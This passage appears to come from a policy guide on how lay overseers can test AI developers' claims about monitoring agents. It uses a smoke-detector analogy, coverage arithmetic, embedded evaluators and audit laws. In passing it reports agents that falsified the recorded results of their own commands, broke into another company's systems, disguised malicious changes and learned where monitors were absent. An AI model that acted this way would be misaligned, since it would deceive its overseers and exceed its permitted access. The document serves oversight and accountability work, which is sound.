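| 4 | What is the number, out of how many, and under what conditions? | Reasoning and arithmetic |
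| 5 | What did the developer tell investors, customers and researchers? | Reasoning, plus an experiment on speakers with two audiences |
| 6 | How does a critic with the same access reply? | Several experiments with non-expert judges |
| 7 | What evidence would make the developer withdraw the claim? | Reasoning |

Suppose a developer asks a state agency for permission to run its AI agents overnight with no staff on duty, and writes, "Our monitoring is like a smoke detector." The agency's director, a lawyer, doesn't know that the monitor runs on 60% of the agents' activity and catches 80% of the bad cases in that portion.

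### Where does the comparison break down?

The director could start by listing what she expects of a smoke detector: it is always on, there is one in every room that needs it, it goes off within a minute or so, and somebody hears it. Then she can ask the developer which of these are untrue of its monitor. Otherwise, according to Gentner's account of analogy, she would assume that most of them are true. Writing the list may also make her less sure that she understands the monitor, just as people became less sure that they understood a zip when Rozenblit and Keil asked them to explain how it works.

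An honest engineer would answer that the monitor doesn't cover every room. He might also point out a difference she hadn't thought of. Unlike a fire, an agent that expects someone to check its work can disguise what it did, and some of the July 2026 agents altered the recorded results of their own commands.

No experiment seems to have tested whether this question helps, and a developer can easily evade it by naming a harmless difference, such as that its monitor makes no noise. The director can make that harder by asking which difference would matter most to someone who wanted to refuse permission. The answer may also already be in the paperwork. For example, page nine of Ben Brooks's written testimony gave the main exception to his claim that models don't store their training data.

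### What does it predict about a case on record?

If the monitor works like a smoke detector, it should go off soon after an agent does something dangerous. To test this, the director can ask for a list of past incidents, choose a few herself and check when the monitor went off.

OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack fails this kind of test, because many of the agents that supposedly broke in to steal the answers could already produce them. An overseer who knew nothing about hacking could see the problem from the order of events alone.

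If the director chooses five incidents at random, a monitor that catches half of all bad cases has only about a 3% chance of catching all five. Five successes are very weak evidence if the developer chooses the incidents, because it could choose ones the monitor is known to catch.

The developer may know about most of the incidents on the list because the monitor caught them. If so, the monitor will pass the test no matter how many others it missed. Incidents found in other ways are a fairer test. For example, Hugging Face discovered its own break-in, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs.

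She should also ask whether the monitor was on. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reports that 29 House members asked OpenAI in August how it monitored agents during testing. They cited a news report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests.

### Do all the omissions favour the speaker?

If a developer left facts out only to save space, some of the omitted facts would support its case and others would weaken it. Suppose the director's staff find five relevant facts in the developer's technical report that its letter doesn't mention. Four count against permission: the monitor's coverage, its miss rate, its frequent false alarms, and the fact that alerts can wait until morning. The fifth, that a second team rereads a sample of the unmonitored activity, counts in favour.

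If each omission were equally likely to count for or against permission, at least four of the five would count against it about 19% of the time, so finding four is weak evidence of a slant. Even five out of five would happen about 3% of the time. The way staff search weakens the evidence further, because those looking for unflattering omissions will mostly find those.

The test also can't show why the letter is slanted. Forensic experts leaned towards whichever side they thought had hired them, apparently without realising it. An engineer who did the same would leave the same pattern as a press office that slanted the letter on purpose. A press office could also pass the test by admitting one or two harmless faults.

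The experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin supports the premise that speakers hold back bad results, but it didn't test whether counting omissions would help listeners. The list is more useful to the director than the count because it gives her four specific things to ask about.

### What is the number, out of how many, and under what conditions?

The developer could truthfully say that its monitor "catches 80% of the dangerous behaviour it sees". The last two words are easy to miss, but the monitor sees only 60% of the activity. If the bad cases are spread evenly over all of it, the share that the monitor catches is

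$$0.60 \times 0.80 = 0.48$$

so it misses slightly more than half. They may not be spread evenly, however, and the answer depends heavily on where they are.

| Share of bad cases that fall in monitored activity | Share of all bad cases caught |
|---|---|
| 30% | 24% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 90% | 72% |

A developer that monitors its riskiest work first might be in the bottom row, while one whose agents have figured out where they aren't monitored might be in the top row.

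The director also needs to know where the 80% came from. The developer probably planted some bad cases and counted how many the monitor flagged. If so, the figure applies to agents that misbehave in those ways. It is reasonable to ask for this information, since OpenAI, itself a developer, wrote in May 2026 that the most useful evaluation reports specify what claim the test was designed to check and share the evidence that the result is valid. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also recommends giving enough context to judge how far a result applies elsewhere. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers similar advice as a checklist, which includes who did the audit, what it covered and what access the auditors had.

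This advice comes from people who run evaluations and isn't evidence that numbers help lay people. Mock jurors barely distinguished between very different likelihood ratios, so a bare figure may not help much. A statement like "Out of every 100 dangerous acts, we would miss 52" is probably harder to misread.

### What did the developer tell other people?

Suppose the developer told investors that it had cut costs by monitoring only 60% of its agents' activity, and reported in a research paper that the monitor caught 80% of planted cases. Neither audience had any reason to multiply the two figures, but someone on the director's staff who had both documents could do so and get the 48% without asking the developer anything.

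A non-expert can compare what a developer tells different audiences about the same system. This test follows from Farrell and Gibbons's theory of speakers with two audiences, since a developer that wants to look powerful to one audience and harmless to another may describe the system differently to each. In the United States, the version for investors deserves particular attention because investors, unlike senators, can sue over a half-truth that misled them.

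A contradiction between a developer's explanations doesn't prove much by itself, because large companies often contradict themselves by accident. OpenAI published two conflicting accounts on the same day of why its agents attacked Hugging Face, perhaps because different people wrote them. A careful company can also mislead without contradicting itself, by telling every audience the same half-truth.

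Battaglini and Makarov's experiment supports the theory, but nobody asked the listeners to compare versions. The listeners did not fully account for the other audience, so overseers probably won't compare versions unless it is somebody's job.

### How does a critic with the same access reply?

This test has the strongest evidence. In several experiments, non-expert judges did better after a debate than after hearing one advocate. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing a case for each side, so the director may not need a live hearing and could instead ask the developer and the critic for two pages each.

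A critic with the monitoring records would immediately notice the missing 40% and could tell the director what it consists of. She can relax if it is agents correcting spelling in internal documents, but not if it is agents writing the code that trains the next model. Without the records, a critic could say only that monitors often have gaps. Since that is true of every developer, it would probably make the director more sceptical of all of them without helping her tell them apart.

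The test fails in practice mainly because few critics have that kind of access. A critic can also exaggerate, or be sure that a long argument contains a mistake without being able to find it.

### What evidence would make the developer withdraw the claim?

An overseer learns nothing about a system from a claim that no result could count against. "Our monitoring is like a smoke detector" is nearly such a claim, because real smoke detectors sometimes fail too, so the developer could repeat it after almost any accident. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the July attack and so has experience trying to check such claims.

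A better answer from the developer would be, "We will plant 20 dangerous acts at random across all our agents' activity, and withdraw the claim if the monitor catches fewer than 13." A monitor that caught 80% of all dangerous acts would pass this test about 97% of the time, while this one, which catches 48%, would pass about 10% of the time.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) has four claims that could replace vaguer reassurances. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's efforts to align or control it. The developer should be able to say that:

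1. training didn't reward subversion;
2. strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it;
3. the model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally;
4. the developer would detect reasoning about it.

One recorded attempt would refute the third claim. The fourth is roughly what the director wants to know about the smoke detector. *Declare and Justify* (2024) makes the related argument that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations.

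These suggestions rest on reasoning rather than direct evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory suggests asking the developer before it sees the results, because afterwards it can usually find a story to fit them. The test fails if the developer names a condition that will never arise, or if it breaks its promise and nobody holds it to account. The planted acts may also be much cruder than those of an agent that is trying to hide.

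### When an honest developer fails a test

Suppose each of the seven tests wrongly fails an honest, accurate account 10% of the time, and these errors are independent. Then 52% of such accounts would fail at least one test (1 − 0.9⁷). An overseer who took any failure as a sign of dishonesty would distrust most honest developers, so one failed test should lead only to another question.

Distrust can delay safe products and make extra work for small companies that have few people to answer letters. It may also teach developers to be vague. Suppose two developers have identical monitors. One tells the director that its monitor catches 48% of bad cases, and she refuses permission. The other compares its monitor to a smoke detector without giving the figure, and she grants permission. The first developer now has a reason to leave out the figure next year.

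She can avoid this by asking both developers for the figure and treating a refusal as worse than an answer of 48%. She could also offer the candid developer conditional permission, for instance to run agents overnight as long as someone is on duty to watch the activity the monitor doesn't cover.

Not every claim needs all seven tests. A legislator with five minutes could ask the developer for the number and for the evidence that would change the developer's mind, then leave the other tests to staff.

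### Staff who work for the overseer

Comparing documents and checking old incidents can take days, which few officials can spare. Lieu (2025), a California congressman, wants the House to turn its AI task force into a select committee with dedicated staff and the power to put witnesses under oath. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues for a joint committee of the House and Senate.

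Staff can test a simplification by asking simple factual questions. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), lawmakers asked Anthropic for three dates for each of its incidents: when the test began, when the model got into another company's systems, and when Anthropic found out. A company can answer such questions in a line, would struggle to answer them with an analogy, and has few good excuses for refusing. The letter also asked for all of Anthropic's logs, but a company can cite security or trade secrets to refuse that kind of request.

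In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that the government must evaluate systemic failures to work toward meaningful regulation. In the smoke detector example, this would mean asking not only what happened on one particular night, but also how the developer decides which activity to leave unmonitored and whether other developers do the same.

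Cost limits what staff can do. The computing alone for METR's six-day investigation was worth about $400,000, and Congress would probably struggle to match AI companies' salaries. A few specialists could ask better questions and spot evasive answers, but somebody else would have to examine the records.

### Investigators who can get the records

METR wants companies to track all incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. By May 2026, it had documented 44 incidents across four developers, according to The Decoder. Investigators would first establish what happened, including whether the agent tried to deceive people and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and check whether the developer's planned fix would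 address it.

To do this, METR says, investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. For a deeper study, researchers could remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts that a full investigation might take weeks or months, but suggests narrower ones could supply basic facts sooner.

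A proposal like this depends on the developer's consent unless the law requires it. The two experts Common Dreams quoted said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". The federal body they want would have its own investigators and could bring in groups such as METR. The House bill on security audits would instead have the Department of Commerce accredit the auditors, according to Reuters.

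Developers have good reasons to keep some records confidential. Transcripts of an attack can contain working passwords and details of unrepaired security flaws, and competitors would want to see the training data. These are better arguments against publishing the records than against letting an official investigator read them in private.

Cotra would still publish as much of the evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can judge the investigators. If investigators give only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether they were rigorous or whether the company picked them for being friendly. Cotra concedes that limited staff and redactions make complete openness impossible, and that METR's own report left out its code and the prompts it gave its AI readers.

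### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing this late couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend more on the company than on the model. For example, the company's monitors may not cover every place where it uses the model, and only someone inside the company is likely to notice the gap.

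Large developers accepted the idea in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers had received this access. In November, Apollo announced that six of its staff would spend four months working inside OpenAI. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert their developer, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

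Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But the supervisors have more power, because a bank can't dismiss them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

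The objection is a strong argument against calling embedded evaluators supervisors but a weaker one against using them as a source of information, because METR published an account of the July attack that contradicted OpenAI's on an important point. Still, evaluators know that a company could end the arrangement after one such report.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) tries to reduce this dependence. The open letter asks companies to:

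- choose evaluators that have no other significant business with them and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find;
- bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagree;
- allow evaluators to publish their methods, findings and terms of access;
- protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- give them the access that senior employees doing the same work have.

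The third condition conflicts with some existing practice. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI's outside testers worked under non-disclosure agreements before a release and needed approval to publish their findings, but they could publish freely about their own tests of the released model. The letter would permit only temporary redactions, to protect, for example, privacy, security and intellectual property. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agrees that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. An overseer can therefore learn what Apollo was unable to examine, even if OpenAI withholds a finding.

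Independent funding would help too. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims still rest on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from firms they select, and proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. However, there may be too few evaluators. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testing still depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. Even with full cooperation, six people working at one company for four months is a small team.

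An overseer should ask what the evaluators found and what they couldn't look at. A developer's statement that "METR has access to our systems" is true and reassuring, but it doesn't include what METR found. The British government's AI Security Institute is cautious even about its own findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that independent evaluations can check companies' claims, but that the science is too young for them to certify a system as safe.

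### What an Illinois auditor could catch

From 2028, Illinois will at least require one kind of outside check, an annual audit. Much of the auditor's work will be checking whether the developer followed its own safety framework, so how much the auditor can catch depends on how the developer wrote that framework.

Suppose the smoke-detector company promises in its framework to "monitor agent activity for signs of danger". An auditor who finds that the monitor covers 60% of activity may have to conclude that the company has kept its promise. If the company instead promises to monitor at least 95% of activity and to plant test cases every month, the auditor can check both by counting, and 60% coverage breaks the promise. Illinois officials could therefore get more from the audits if they pressed developers for measurable promises before 2028.

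The auditor also depends on the developer for its fee, even though neither may have a financial interest in the other. Auditors may lean towards their clients, as forensic experts do, particularly when judging what counts as substantial compliance. An accreditation body that assigned and paid auditors would make them less dependent on developers.

Narrow audits can achieve very little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. Those audits seem to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The paper warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than the public, for example if a company can point to a clean audit that never examined the main risk.

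Other states are trying different approaches. In Massachusetts, the Senate has approved a measure under which the most capable models would have to undergo catastrophic-risk testing by independent evaluators, who would therefore examine the models as well as the paperwork. But the House version of the bill omits it, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). California passed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and the other creating a register of evaluators. The governor has also asked experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

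### When the developer is relying on a summary too

Staff, investigators and auditors could all do their jobs well and still depend on a summary that no person has checked. An executive who tells a committee what the company's agents did may be repeating, in good faith, what another agent wrote. The OpenAI researcher whom Kokotajlo quoted to senators said engineers were coming to depend on the models "even to perceive the world", and admitted struggling to engage deeply with the models' explanations all day. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites Anthropic's measurement that Claude models lead 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

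This weakens several of the seven tests. The omissions in an AI-written summary may favour the agents it describes rather than the company, as when METR's AI reader failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change. Comparing what the developer told different audiences won't help if every version came from the same faulty summary. A critic who uses the same model to read the same records may repeat its mistakes.

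An overseer can also ask who read the records and how many they read. If AI summaries misdescribe 5% of transcripts, a person who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad summary (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Checking 60 ordinary customer conversations might take a day or two. Checking 60 transcripts as long as those from July would take one person about a year and a half, even at a million tokens each.

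In such cases the developer could have the AI reader cite a passage for every claim in its summary, and have a person check 60 of those passages instead. That would catch unsupported claims, but not events the summary omits. To look for omissions, the developer could plant a few serious incidents in the transcripts and check whether the summary includes them.
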